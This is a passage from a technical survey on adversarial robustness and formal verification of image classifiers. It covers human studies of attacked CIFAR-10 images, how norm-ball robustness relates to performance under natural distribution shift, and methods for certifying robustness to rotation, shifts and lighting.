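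The people were right on about 64% of the attacked images on average, and GPT-4 on 44%. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. This rule made 727 images invalid. About 39% of those were "deceptive", meaning that most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network, and the rest were ambiguous. Without the invalid images, estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46% and the network's to 79.49%.

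This limits how high a meaningful robustness score can be. A network that always agrees with people would contradict the dataset label on the roughly 284 deceptive images, so it could score at most about 97%. If it also missed the dataset label on all the ambiguous images, it would score about 93%. A network that scored above 97% would have to give the original label to images where most people see something else. The same limit applies to certified accuracy, since a certificate for a ball that contains a deceptive image proves that the network disagrees with people about that image.

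The exact limit could be higher or lower. AutoAttack targeted the network, and an attack aimed at people might find deceptive images in other balls too. On the other hand, three researchers from one team are a very small sample, and CIFAR-10 images are so small and blurry that people also misread between 11% and 15% of the clean versions of these images. Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling laws, which extrapolate from many training runs, also level off near 90%. They take the match as support for the human estimate, but part of it could be coincidence. Either way, the limit is far above the certified accuracies that verifiers have achieved on CIFAR-10, so it matters more for interpreting future scores than present ones.

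If the right label describes what is in front of the camera, editing the pixels never changes it, but a classifier can't always recover that label from the image alone. If someone tampers with a bus's camera feed so that no person could see the pedestrian in front of the bus, the operator would still want the system to brake. That is a reasonable goal for the whole system, but the altered image could be identical to an unaltered photograph of an empty street, and the classifier has to give both the same answer.

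### What later work adds

More recent papers disagree about whether changes of 8/255 affect what people see. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, state that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool humans. But *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that for some CIFAR-100 images altered within 8/255, people at a lecture chose the label the attack was aiming for. This is weak evidence, because the test was informal and the audience chose from a limited set of classes.

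Both views may be right about different networks. Changes that nobody notices are enough to fool an ordinary network. They no longer fool a very robust one, so an attack that succeeds is more likely to have altered what the image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attacks on robust networks were more likely to fool people. If so, label changes inside the ball would make up a larger share of the remaining failures as networks improve.

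Most networks are still far from that point. Salvatore and colleagues found that the set of images a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for real photographs of the class. The set includes images that look like noise to a person. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, since people also recognise a cat under faint noise, which varies in every dimension. But the gap was still very large for the most robust networks in the study.

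Better human studies would help settle the question. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test for MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a "Cannot tell" button next to the ten class labels. Without that option, a person who sees only noise has to guess and picks the right label one time in ten, so the results overstate how recognisable the images are.

Other researchers have changed the definition of an attack. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts a perturbation as adversarial only if the true label stays the same. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) makes a similar distinction and notes that the standard robust error is only an upper bound on vulnerability to label-preserving changes. Under the standard definition, a network fails if it changes its answer when a 3 becomes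 a 5, even though the new answer is correct. The new definitions fix this, but they depend on the labelling oracle, so a verifier cannot use them on photographs.

### Does the separation between classes settle the question?

Yang and colleagues' measurements of the separation between classes seem to offer a stronger defence of the usual radii. In all four datasets, apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images, the closest images from different classes were more than 2ε apart at typical values of ε. For the Street View House Numbers dataset, the smallest distance was 0.094 after they removed three bad examples, compared with a typical radius of 0.031. For a reduced version of ImageNet, it was 0.180, compared with 0.005.

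At that distance the balls around two images don't overlap, so robustness at one never conflicts with robustness at the other. But the distance between the images doesn't determine where the right label changes. Suppose an image of a 3 and an image of a 5 are 0.8 apart, and we morph one into the other. People might start to see a 5 at a distance of 0.25 from the 3, or at 0.6, or they might see an 8 or nothing recognisable on the way.

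On MNIST, the label people give an image can change inside the ball even when images of different digits in the dataset are more than twice the radius apart. Yang and colleagues found that training images of different digits are at least 0.737 apart, which is more than twice a radius of 0.3. Yet people changed their label on 26% of the hand-edited images at that radius. At a radius of 0.4, they changed it on 88%, although test images are at least 0.812 from training images of other digits, which is also more than twice the radius.

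Tramèr and colleagues explain how a network can be too robust and still do well on the test set. In a simplified version of their model, each input has two features. The first is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the right label. The second is +1 or −1. Its sign is almost unrelated to the label in the wider world but nearly always matches it in the cleaned-up dataset. A classifier that uses only the second feature is therefore almost perfect on the dataset and robust to any change smaller than 1. But changing the first feature by just over 0.5 can reverse the right label, and the classifier's output stays the same. Inputs from different classes are usually 2 apart in this dataset, so their separation would seem to justify a radius of almost 1, about twice the distance at which the right label changes. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels plays a similar role in MNIST,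 where it predicts the digit 8 fairly well.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured particular images, not the full range of possible ones, but reply that any very similar images from different classes are rare enough not to appear in the test sets. This is a good argument about unaltered photographs, which matters because the right label only has to be constant over images in the ball that belong to the operating domain. If the domain contains only unaltered photographs, the label is probably constant at 8/255, but mainly because the ball contains hardly any photographs other than the one at its centre. If the domain includes images that an attacker has altered, the rest of the ball matters, and so do the deceptive images that Bartoldson and colleagues found.

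A smaller radius makes a label change less likely. None of the human studies above tested the smaller standard radii of 1/255 and 2/255, but a label change at those radii would be surprising for most images. However, shrinking the ball makes the coverage problem worse, and on MNIST the balls already contain no test images at a radius of 0.2.

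## Does norm-ball robustness predict performance on images that occur in use?

Norm-ball robustness might predict correct perception even though it does not imply it. If robust networks performed better in fog, with a new camera or on an unfamiliar street, a robustness proof would be indirect evidence of good perception. Experiments from 2017 to 2020 support this for noise and some kinds of blur, but robust networks did worse than ordinary ones in fog and at low contrast. On newly collected photographs, robustness mostly made little difference. Nearly all of these experiments used adversarial training, which makes a network harder to attack but does not prove that it is robust.

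### How researchers make the comparison

Researchers train one network in the ordinary way and another to be robust, then test both under distribution shift, meaning on images that differ from those in the training set. The test images are either new photographs or dataset images altered with software, for instance by adding artificial fog.

Accuracy on the new images can mislead, as an example from Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, shows. One network falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on the shifted one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second network is more accurate on both sets, but the shift costs it 14 points instead of 5. Taori and colleagues therefore use two measures:

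> effective robustness: ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))
>
> relative robustness: τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. The function β, a curve fitted to ordinary networks, predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy. The network f′ is f with a robustness method added. A positive ρ means a network does better on the shifted images than its standard accuracy predicts. A positive τ means the method raised accuracy on those images. A method that sharply lowers standard accuracy can have a positive ρ and a negative τ, and anyone who deploys the network would then have been better off without the method.

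### Noise, blur and weather

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard tests for altered images. Its ImageNet-C dataset applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. A companion dataset, ImageNet-P, measures how often a network's answer changes over sequences in which the image changes slightly from frame to frame. When the image was gradually rescaled, ResNet-18, an ordinary network, changed its answer in 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames.

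Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested a network trained with a defence against L∞ attacks. On a smaller version of ImageNet-P, its answers flipped 41% less often, even though other researchers had already defeated the defence. This is evidence that L∞ training can help with everyday changes, although the test measures stability rather than accuracy.

The accuracy results are more mixed. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) and *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of the corruption test. The table shows some of Yin and colleagues' results, averaged over the five severities. AutoAugment is a training method that applies varied edits to the images and is not designed to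 improve norm-ball robustness. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast edits to keep the test fair.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 87% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 83% | 78% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 76% |
| Pixelation | 73% | 85% | 71% |
| Defocus blur | 85% | 84% | 92% |
| Snow | 85% | 83% | 89% |
| Brightness | 95% | 87% | 96% |
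| Contrast | 82% | 77% | 95% |
| Fog | 90% | 73% | 95% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77% | 81% | 86% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on eight types of image corruption and lowered it on seven, including snow, fog and brightness. The losses were largest at high severity. Ford and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3% on the most severe contrast change, and from 76.6% to 44.2% on the most severe fog.

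Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on how one averages the results. Mean accuracy rose by about four points, but the benchmark's official score, mean corruption error, got 8% worse. That score divides the adversarially trained network's error on each corruption by the ordinary network's and averages the ratios. On glass blur, the error fell from 43% to 20%, a ratio of 0.46. On brightness, it rose from 5% to 13%, a ratio of 2.6, which outweighs the gain on glass blur in the average.

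Whether the adversarially trained network makes fewer errors than the ordinary one depends on how often the system meets corrupted images. If they came in the same mixture as in the benchmark, they would have to make up more than about 71% of all images before the adversarially trained network made fewer errors. AutoAugment had the best average on corrupted images and the highest clean accuracy, so it would have been a better choice than training for norm-ball robustness even for an engineer who expected mostly corrupted images.

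### Why robust networks handle noise better than fog

Ford and colleagues explain the improvement on noisy images with the formula behind randomized smoothing. If the boundary between the right label and a wrong one is flat, the share of noisy copies that the network mislabels determines the distance to the nearest error. With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image in L2 distance. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is σ√3072, or about 5.5, away, so the network should have an adversarial example more than 20 times closer than that. Real boundaries are not flat, but the distances that Ford and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were close to what the formula predicts. Moving the boundary away from the image therefore reduces errors in noise, and vice versa.

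Because of this link, testing a network on noisy images is a check on claims of robustness that takes little compute. In *RobustBench*, a public comparison of robust networks, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) warn that evaluations by attack are error-prone and often overestimate robustness. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that later attacks had broken, and found that none of these defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

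The geometric explanation does not account for fog, which changes neighbouring pixels together. Yin and colleagues proposed an explanation based on spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse ones (low frequency), which form broad areas of light and dark, to fine ones (high frequency), which form sharp edges and texture. Noise contains more fine pattern than natural photographs do, while fog and contrast changes are mostly coarse. They suggested that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine patterns and rely more on coarse ones, which makes it more accurate on noisy images but less accurate on foggy ones.

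To test this, they added noise of a fixed L2 size that contained only certain frequencies. The ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one when the noise contained only the coarsest patterns, but the adversarially trained network did far better when the noise contained fine patterns. If frequency were the whole explanation, training on random noise with the same frequencies as fog should have prepared a network for fog. Instead, it lowered accuracy on the most severe fog from 74% to 46%.

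MNIST is an exception even for noise. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained MNIST network was 78.2% accurate in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary one. In pepper noise, the accuracies were 27.5% and 81.4%. The robust network seems to have learned a threshold like the black-and-white classifier's in the previous section. Such a threshold gives no protection against large changes to a few pixels.

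### Rotations and translations

Rotations and shifts usually move an image outside the ball, so they test whether robustness carries over to other harmless changes. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated MNIST and CIFAR-10 images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 3 pixels in each direction. They tried 775 combinations on each image and counted the network as correct only if it gave the right label every time.

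| Network | Unchanged images | Random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L∞ adversarial training | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ adversarial training | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on rotations and shifts | 91.0% | 92.1% | 71.2% |

L∞ training barely improved worst-case accuracy under shifts and rotations on CIFAR-10, and it greatly reduced it on MNIST, mostly because of the shifts. With shifts alone, worst-case accuracy on MNIST was 89.8% for the ordinary network and 34.1% for the L∞-trained one. With rotations alone, the two were about equal.

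The last row shows that a network of this kind can learn to handle these changes. Engstrom and colleagues trained it on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image. When they combined a small L∞ change with a rotation and shift, the losses in accuracy roughly added up, which suggests that the two kinds of robustness are largely independent. Proofs about rotation therefore need their own specification.

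### New photographs, cameras and places

Deployed systems mostly process new photographs, not artificially corrupted ones. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. One of the test sets, ImageNetV2, consists of new photographs collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. People do about equally well on the old and new images, but every ordinary network does worse on the new ones. Clean accuracy predicts an ordinary network's accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly.

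Norm-ball robustness added nothing to this prediction. Among the networks with special training, the correlation between robustness to norm-bounded attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05. For robustness to artificial corruptions, it was 0.24, also weak. Results were similar on most of the other natural test sets, including ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in varied scenes.

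Video was a partial exception. For each video frame, Taori and colleagues scored the network on the worst of the similar frames just before and after it. On two video datasets, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points, but relative robustness, measured on ResNet-50 networks, was −8.5 and −0.7 points. The adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy between neighbouring frames than expected, but their accuracy started so low that ordinary networks still did better on the worst frames.

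Robust training helped on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and a relative robustness of 5.7 points, so its accuracy on these images improved. Renditions often lack the fine texture of photographs, which may favour a network that has learned to ignore texture.

One reason for the weak link with new photographs may be that most errors inside a norm ball occur on images no camera would produce. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied this on an artificial visual task with a known boundary between the classes. When they allowed only adversarial examples that the task could generate, adversarial errors fell by 90%. The remaining errors were mostly close to the true boundary and resembled ordinary mistakes on difficult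 images. If photographs behave similarly, removing errors from the ball mainly corrects mistakes on images that never occur. But nobody has an exact description of the set of possible photographs, so the 90% figure may not apply to them.

Larger and more varied training sets helped networks with new photographs more than any other method that Taori and colleagues examined, but only a little. In the best case, the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 points to 7.5. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) cites evidence that CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, owes its unusual robustness mainly to the diversity of its training data. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found in 100,000 experiments that pre-training and simple edits to the training images helped, while more complex models offered limited benefits.

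### Do certified networks behave differently?

Certified networks might show a stronger link because their robustness is proved, but few comparisons include them. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, used MNIST-C, a corrupted version of MNIST, to test networks certified at L∞ radii of 0.1 and 0.3. Certified training greatly improved accuracy on some corruptions and significantly reduced it on others. It did better than adversarial training on images reduced to their outlines and worse on images with a stripe across them. Both methods failed when the brightness changed.

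As with adversarial training, the benefit depends on the type of corruption. However, these results come from digits, and robust training affected performance under noise in opposite ways on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the results are weak evidence about certified networks for photographs.

Training on the kind of change that a system will encounter in use seems to work better than training on norm balls. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method in which a generative model learns a natural change, such as a change in weather, and produces images for training the classifier. The largest gains in accuracy over leading adversarially robust classifiers were 20 to 30 percentage points, on tasks with difficult natural conditions. The method needs example images of the change.

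### The cost in clean accuracy

In Yin and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.3% to 87.3%, which more than tripled the error rate on ordinary images, from about 4% to 13%. Engstrom and colleagues' networks lost 12 points on CIFAR-10 but less than one on MNIST.

Certified networks have lost more clean accuracy. Two of the Lipschitz networks described earlier, AOL Large and SLL X-Large, have clean accuracies more than 20 points below that of Yin and colleagues' ordinary network, though the newer LipNeXt narrows the gap. Part of the difference comes from the networks' designs and training rather than their robustness, but someone choosing between these networks would still face the whole difference.

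Robust networks are less accurate on ordinary images partly because they have to give up useful information. Yin and colleagues removed the coarse patterns from ImageNet photographs and kept only fine ones that people can barely see. Networks trained and tested on these images were still about 50% accurate. Such patterns help to identify the object, but a small change to the pixels can erase or imitate them, so a network that relies on them cannot be robust. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea to medical images and notes that features destroyed by tiny adversarial changes may withstand other changes, such as blur or different contrast. Giving them up may therefore lower accuracy without making the network any safer in use.

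### Are real attackers limited to small pixel changes?

The usual answer to these results is that norm-ball robustness was meant for attackers, not for fog. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined that claim. They found that well over fifty papers on defences used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may change it by at most ε. They then looked for real attackers who face those limits and found that most have far more freedom:

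- Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen.
- A spammer can design an image from scratch, so there is no original image to stay close to.
- A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can show the camera anything at all.
- Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which requires no knowledge of neural networks.

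Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing case in which an attacker's altered image had to be indistinguishable from the original. They add that a car has to cope with missing and fallen signs anyway, and that making a classifier robust to invisible changes is not obviously an improvement if it then reads unaltered signs less accurately.

This is a strong objection to treating a robustness proof as proof of security, but counterexamples can still do harm. An attacker who may make large changes may also make small ones. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter controls every pixel and can use a faint alteration if it fools the filter. A counterexample in the ball is therefore a real weakness in such a system, even though a proof would rule out only one of the attacker's options. Gilmer and colleagues direct their criticism at papers that claim to improve security,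 and they accept that there are other reasons to study small perturbations.

### Transfer and human perception

One such reason is that robust training may produce better features, the patterns a network extracts from an image before choosing a label. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) adapted ImageNet-trained networks to 12 other classification tasks, as well as to detecting and outlining objects. Robust networks consistently matched or beat ordinary ones, despite their lower accuracy on ImageNet. This is good evidence for a side benefit of robust training, but each network was trained further on the new task, which doesn't happen when a deployed system encounters an unfamiliar street.

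There is also some evidence that robust networks use patterns more like the ones people use. Yin and colleagues found that the changes needed to fool an adversarially trained network have about the same mix of coarse and fine patterns as natural images, while those that fool an ordinary network contain more fine patterns. They also cite earlier work in which the pixel changes that most affect a robust network's scores looked meaningful to people, and suggest that robust networks' preference for coarse patterns may be the reason. But using similar patterns does not ensure that networks and people give the same answers. In the digit experiments described in the previous section, networks trained at larger radii agreed less with people about images whose correct label had changed.

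### Sensor noise and other small disturbances

Norm-ball robustness is most useful when the ball matches the disturbances that can occur. Suppose an engineer can show that a camera's error never exceeds two brightness steps at any pixel. The L∞ ball of radius 2/255 around the error-free image of a scene then contains every image the camera could record of that scene at that moment. A proof of robustness over the ball covers all of them, including rare error patterns that testing would probably miss.

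Real sensor noise is often closer to Gaussian, which has no fixed limit. Among the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the largest random error is typically about 3.7 standard deviations. The ball of radius 8/255 therefore contains about half of all noisy copies when the standard deviation is 2.2 brightness steps, and almost none when it is much larger. An engineer can estimate the error rate under random noise without a proof, and with little computation, by running the network on noisy copies.

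A proof is more useful against small errors that are not random, such as those from image compression. Ford and colleagues found that an ImageNet network was 57% accurate on images with severe, freshly generated Gaussian noise, but only 10% accurate on the published version of the same test, which stores the noisy images as JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference between the two sets of images, and testing with fresh noise did not reveal the drop in accuracy. A proof would have helped only if the compression errors were small enough to fit inside the ball.

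Norm-ball robustness is also useful to people who build verifiers, whether or not it predicts anything about perception. Bound propagation and branch and bound work on any box of inputs, so improvements made on norm balls also apply to boxes that represent other changes, including some in lighting and camera position.

Norm-ball robustness is mainly useful for predicting performance under changes that disturb fine detail but leave objects in place and preserve the broad pattern of light and dark. Noise, pixelation and JPEG compression are changes of this kind, at least in colour photographs. Fog and contrast changes alter the broad pattern, rotations and shifts move the object, and a photograph from a new place can do both. For these changes, an engineer can learn more from testing the network on a few thousand suitable images than from its certified accuracy.

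## How are rotation, translation, lighting and camera movement verified?

Researchers can prove robustness to a rotation, a shift or a change of lighting directly by replacing the norm ball with the set of images that the change can produce. An early attempt in 2018 certified only a few handwritten digits. The best current tools take seconds to certify a small colour photograph against rotations of up to 10 degrees either way. Proofs for camera movement are much less advanced and cover only movements far smaller than a real camera makes.

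### Why a norm ball misses these changes

A norm ball lets each pixel value change in place, while a geometric perturbation moves the picture across the pixels. Moving a sharp edge between black and white by one pixel changes some values by the full range, about 32 times the usual radius of 8/255. An L∞ ball large enough to include this change contains every possible image.

Lighting causes a similar problem. Adding 0.1 to every pixel of a photograph leaves its content obvious but is three times as large a change as 8/255. In *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018) reported an L∞ distance of 17.16 between an MNIST digit and a brightened copy, and 16.02 between the same digit and a copy with random noise, although the brightened copy was easier to recognise. Any ball around the original that is large enough to contain the brightened copy therefore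 also contains the noisy one. Kouvaros and Lomuscio proposed that verifiers check robustness to named transformations instead.

### Sets of images with a few parameters

Let g(κ) be the image that results from transforming a dataset image x by an amount κ, such as an angle, and let K be the range of amounts to cover. The specification is then:

> f(g(κ)) = y for every κ in K.

κ is one number for a rotation, two for a shift, and a few more for combined changes. By contrast, a norm ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values that can change separately.

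To rotate an image, a program takes each pixel of the new image and rotates its position backwards to find where it came from in the original. That point usually lies between pixel centres, so the program estimates its value by interpolation. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, averages the four surrounding pixels and gives the nearer ones more weight. If the point lies a fraction a of the way across and b of the way down between pixels with values p₀₀, p₁₀, p₀₁ and p₁₁, the result is:

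> (1 − a)(1 − b)p₀₀ + a(1 − b)p₁₀ + (1 − a)b p₀₁ + ab p₁₁.

As the angle grows, the point travels along an arc and passes from one group of four pixels to the next. The graph of the pixel's value against the angle is therefore a curve with kinks. Most verifiers require the set of inputs to have straight sides, so these curves must first be enclosed between simpler bounds.

Interpolation also makes a proof necessary, because it allows infinitely many shifts between whole pixels and testing can only sample them. If a picture could move only by whole pixels, a shift of up to one pixel in each direction would give nine images, and running the network on all nine would check every case.

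### Why a box around the shifted images is too loose

Suppose a row of three pixels has the values 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, and the picture moves right by a fraction t of a pixel. By interpolation, the second and third pixels become:

> x₁ = 0.6 − 0.2t and x₂ = 0.4 + 0.2t, for t from 0 to 1.

Let the network's margin for the correct label be x₁ + x₂ − 0.9. A shift of up to one pixel changes x₁ and x₂ by equal and opposite amounts, so the margin stays at 0.1 and the network is robust to every such shift.

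A box only bounds each pixel between 0.4 and 0.6, so it includes the point (0.4, 0.4). The margin there is −0.1, so a proof over the box fails. No shift produces that point, because x₂ rises whenever x₁ falls.

Researchers can avoid this by giving the verifier both formulas in t, so that t cancels, or by cutting the range of t into k equal pieces and putting a separate box around each. The lowest margin over these boxes is 0.1 − 0.2/k, so three pieces are enough for a proof. Most practical tools combine the two methods.

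The box gets even looser if the tool bounds each step of the interpolation separately. The first pixel is x₁ = (1 − t) × 0.6 + t × 0.4. If the tool ignores the fact that the two weights add up to 1 and lets each be anything from 0 to 1, it computes bounds of 0 and 1 for x₁, which is the full range of pixel values.

### Transformations as constraints or extra layers

Kouvaros and Lomuscio added the transformation in front of the network as extra layers. They then translated the result into linear constraints, some with variables that can only be 0 or 1, and used a solver to search for values of the transformation's parameters that produce a wrong label.

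Lighting is the easiest case. Changing the contrast by α and the brightness by β turns each pixel value p into αp + β, which is exactly linear in α and β for a fixed image. For shifts, Kouvaros and Lomuscio used one 0-or-1 variable for each whole-pixel shift and required exactly one of them to equal 1. Encoding interpolation as well needed more of these variables than the solver could handle, so they represented shifts by fractions of a pixel with an L∞ ball around the shifted image, which needs only two inequalities per pixel. The method therefore still relies partly on the norm ball it was meant to replace.

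They tested an MNIST network with 1,481 neurons and 93% accuracy on 100 images that it classified correctly, with a 200-second limit per image. For shifts of up to one pixel, the solver reached an answer on only 5 images, and none of them was robust. For shifts of up to three pixels, it reached an answer on 63, and again none was robust. Across all the transformations they tried, the solver found at most 7 images to be robust.

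These figures probably understate the network's robustness. Only 2 of 100 images were robust when the contrast changed by at most 1% and the brightness parameter lay between 0.01 and 0.03. A change this small rarely alters a network's answer, so most of the failures may come from the added ball. Some of the counts also conflict. No image was found to be robust to shrinking by factors from 2 to 7, but 7 images were found to be robust to factors from 2 to 9. Any image that is robust over the wider range is also robust over the narrower one, where the solver left only 5 images undecided, too few to account for the 7. The two tests must therefore have differed in some other way.

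Semantify-NN (Mohapatra and colleagues, 2020) also turns the transformation into layers in front of the network, so that an ordinary verifier can process them. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* that this gives looser limits than treating the transformation as a single function. The verifier bounds each sine, cosine and absolute value separately, without accounting for how they depend on each other, as with the two weights above.

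### Linear bounds from samples

DeepG, which Balunović, Baader and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats the path from angle to pixel value as a single function. It encloses each pixel's curve between two straight lines. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how it finds the lower line:

1. Choose some angles in the range and calculate the pixel's value at each.
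2. Find the line that lies on or below all these sample points and as close to them as possible on average.
3. Calculate a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change with the angle. It is needed because the curve may dip below the line between samples.
4. Cut the range into short pieces and measure the gap r at the middle of each. If a piece extends a distance h on either side of its middle, the gap in it is never less than r − Lh.
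5. Move the line down far enough to make up for the lowest of these values.

The line now lies below the curve at every angle, including unsampled ones. The upper line works the same way. Linear bound propagation can then carry formulas in the angle, rather than in the pixel values, through the network.

In Cohen and colleagues' MNIST tests, the gap could change by at most about half the brightness range per degree. Cutting a 1-degree range into 250 pieces gives h = 0.002 degrees, which is half the width of a piece. The uncertainty about the gap is therefore at most about 0.001 of the brightness range, or a quarter of one brightness step.

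DeepG is precise but slow, because it solves a separate optimisation problem for each pixel and then keeps splitting the range until the correction is small enough. Cohen and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, removed both bottlenecks in a tool called Super-DeepG. They proved that the best line always touches at least one sample point, since otherwise raising it slightly would improve it, so the tool can list the candidate lines and choose among them with a formula. It also splits the range into a fixed number of equal pieces, which lets a graphics processor work on all the pixels at once. For CIFAR-10 rotations, Super-DeepG certified the same images as DeepG while cutting the time per image from 2,390 seconds to 7.6, or to 1.9 with fewer samples. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, because DeepG cannot use a graphics processor.

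### Better bounds or smaller pieces

Batten and colleagues instead bounded each pixel's curve with two straight lines on each side, taking the higher of the two below the curve and the lower of the two above it. Two lines can follow a bend more closely than one. On a small convolutional MNIST network, with the whole range covered in a single proof, this raised the share of 50 images certified for a 10-degree rotation from 20% to 48%. For shearing, which slants the picture, the share rose from 18% to 50%.

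The advantage of two lines over one nearly vanished once Batten and colleagues cut the range into pieces, because a curve bends little over a short range and one line already follows it closely. For a CIFAR-10 network under a combined rotation of 2 degrees and shearing of 2%, they certified 65.0% of images with single lines and 66.0% with two. DeepG had certified 54.2%, so nearly all the gain over it came from Batten and colleagues' more exact verifier.

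Batten and colleagues argue against splitting the range into many pieces because each piece needs its own verifier run. That matters less on a graphics processor. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, Cohen and colleagues certified 86 of 100 images with 6-degree pieces, compared with 91 for Batten and colleagues' method. With 1-degree pieces, Cohen and colleagues certified 98, in 0.4 seconds per image instead of 28.

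FGV, a tool from *Provable Defense against Geometric Transformations* (2022), splits the range of a transformation into pieces and puts a plain box around each one. This is very fast, but the pieces must be tiny. On a CIFAR-10 network trained for this kind of proof, FGV certified 63.2% of images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, using 100,000 pieces of 0.0002 degrees for each image. On a network without such training, it levelled off at 23% even with ten million pieces, while Super-DeepG certified 65% with twenty.

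Splitting also makes norm-ball proofs useful here. Suppose no pixel value changes by more than 0.4 per degree, which is roughly the limit in Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. Every rotation within 0.01 degrees of a given angle then lies in a ball of radius 1/255 around the image at that angle. About 1,000 such balls, centred on copies of the photograph rotated to evenly spaced angles, would cover all rotations of up to 10 degrees. The balls contain far more images than the rotated copies, so the proof is harder than necessary, but any norm-ball verifier could attempt it.

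### Certified rates in 2026

The table shows Super-DeepG's results on the first 100 test images of each dataset. None of the TinyImageNet networks were specially trained for geometric changes.

| Dataset and change | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified for the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98% |
| MNIST, shift up to 1 pixel in each direction | 99% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65% |
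| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 1% | 79% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10, shearing up to 2% | 72% | 69% |
| TinyImageNet, rotation up to 5° | 59% | 18% |
| TinyImageNet, scaling up to 2% | 59% | 36% |
| TinyImageNet, shearing up to 2% | 59% | 48% |

The three CIFAR-10 rows come from different networks, so their accuracies on unchanged images differ. The MNIST rotation result could not be higher, because every image the network classified correctly received a certificate.

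A 10-degree rotation is plainly visible and moves the corners of a CIFAR-10 image by about four pixels. The scaling and shearing ranges are much smaller. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image by 1% moves its edge by less than a fifth of a pixel. A car's image grows by about 1% when its distance falls from 10 metres to 9.9. The 75% figure is therefore weak evidence that the network recognises the same object at different distances.

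The rates are also imprecise because they come from only 100 images. At 95% confidence, the statistical formula given earlier subtracts 12 points from each. For CIFAR-10 rotations, this gives a lower bound of 53% on the share of new images from the same source that would get the right label at every angle up to 10 degrees. The lower bound for TinyImageNet rotations is only 6%.

Training for geometric proofs has not yet helped on TinyImageNet. The networks trained for FGV were about 26% accurate on unchanged images, and both tools certified about 13% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees. The ordinary network in the table did better on both measures, but the comparison is rough because it was tested on 100 images and the FGV-trained networks were tested on 10,000.

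Cohen and colleagues want to verify networks that detect runways while an aircraft lands. Their results so far are for classifiers, and they name object detection as the next step. When the image rotates, the box around the runway should move with it, so a detector's specification has to state where the box belongs at each angle.

### Searching the parameters for the worst case

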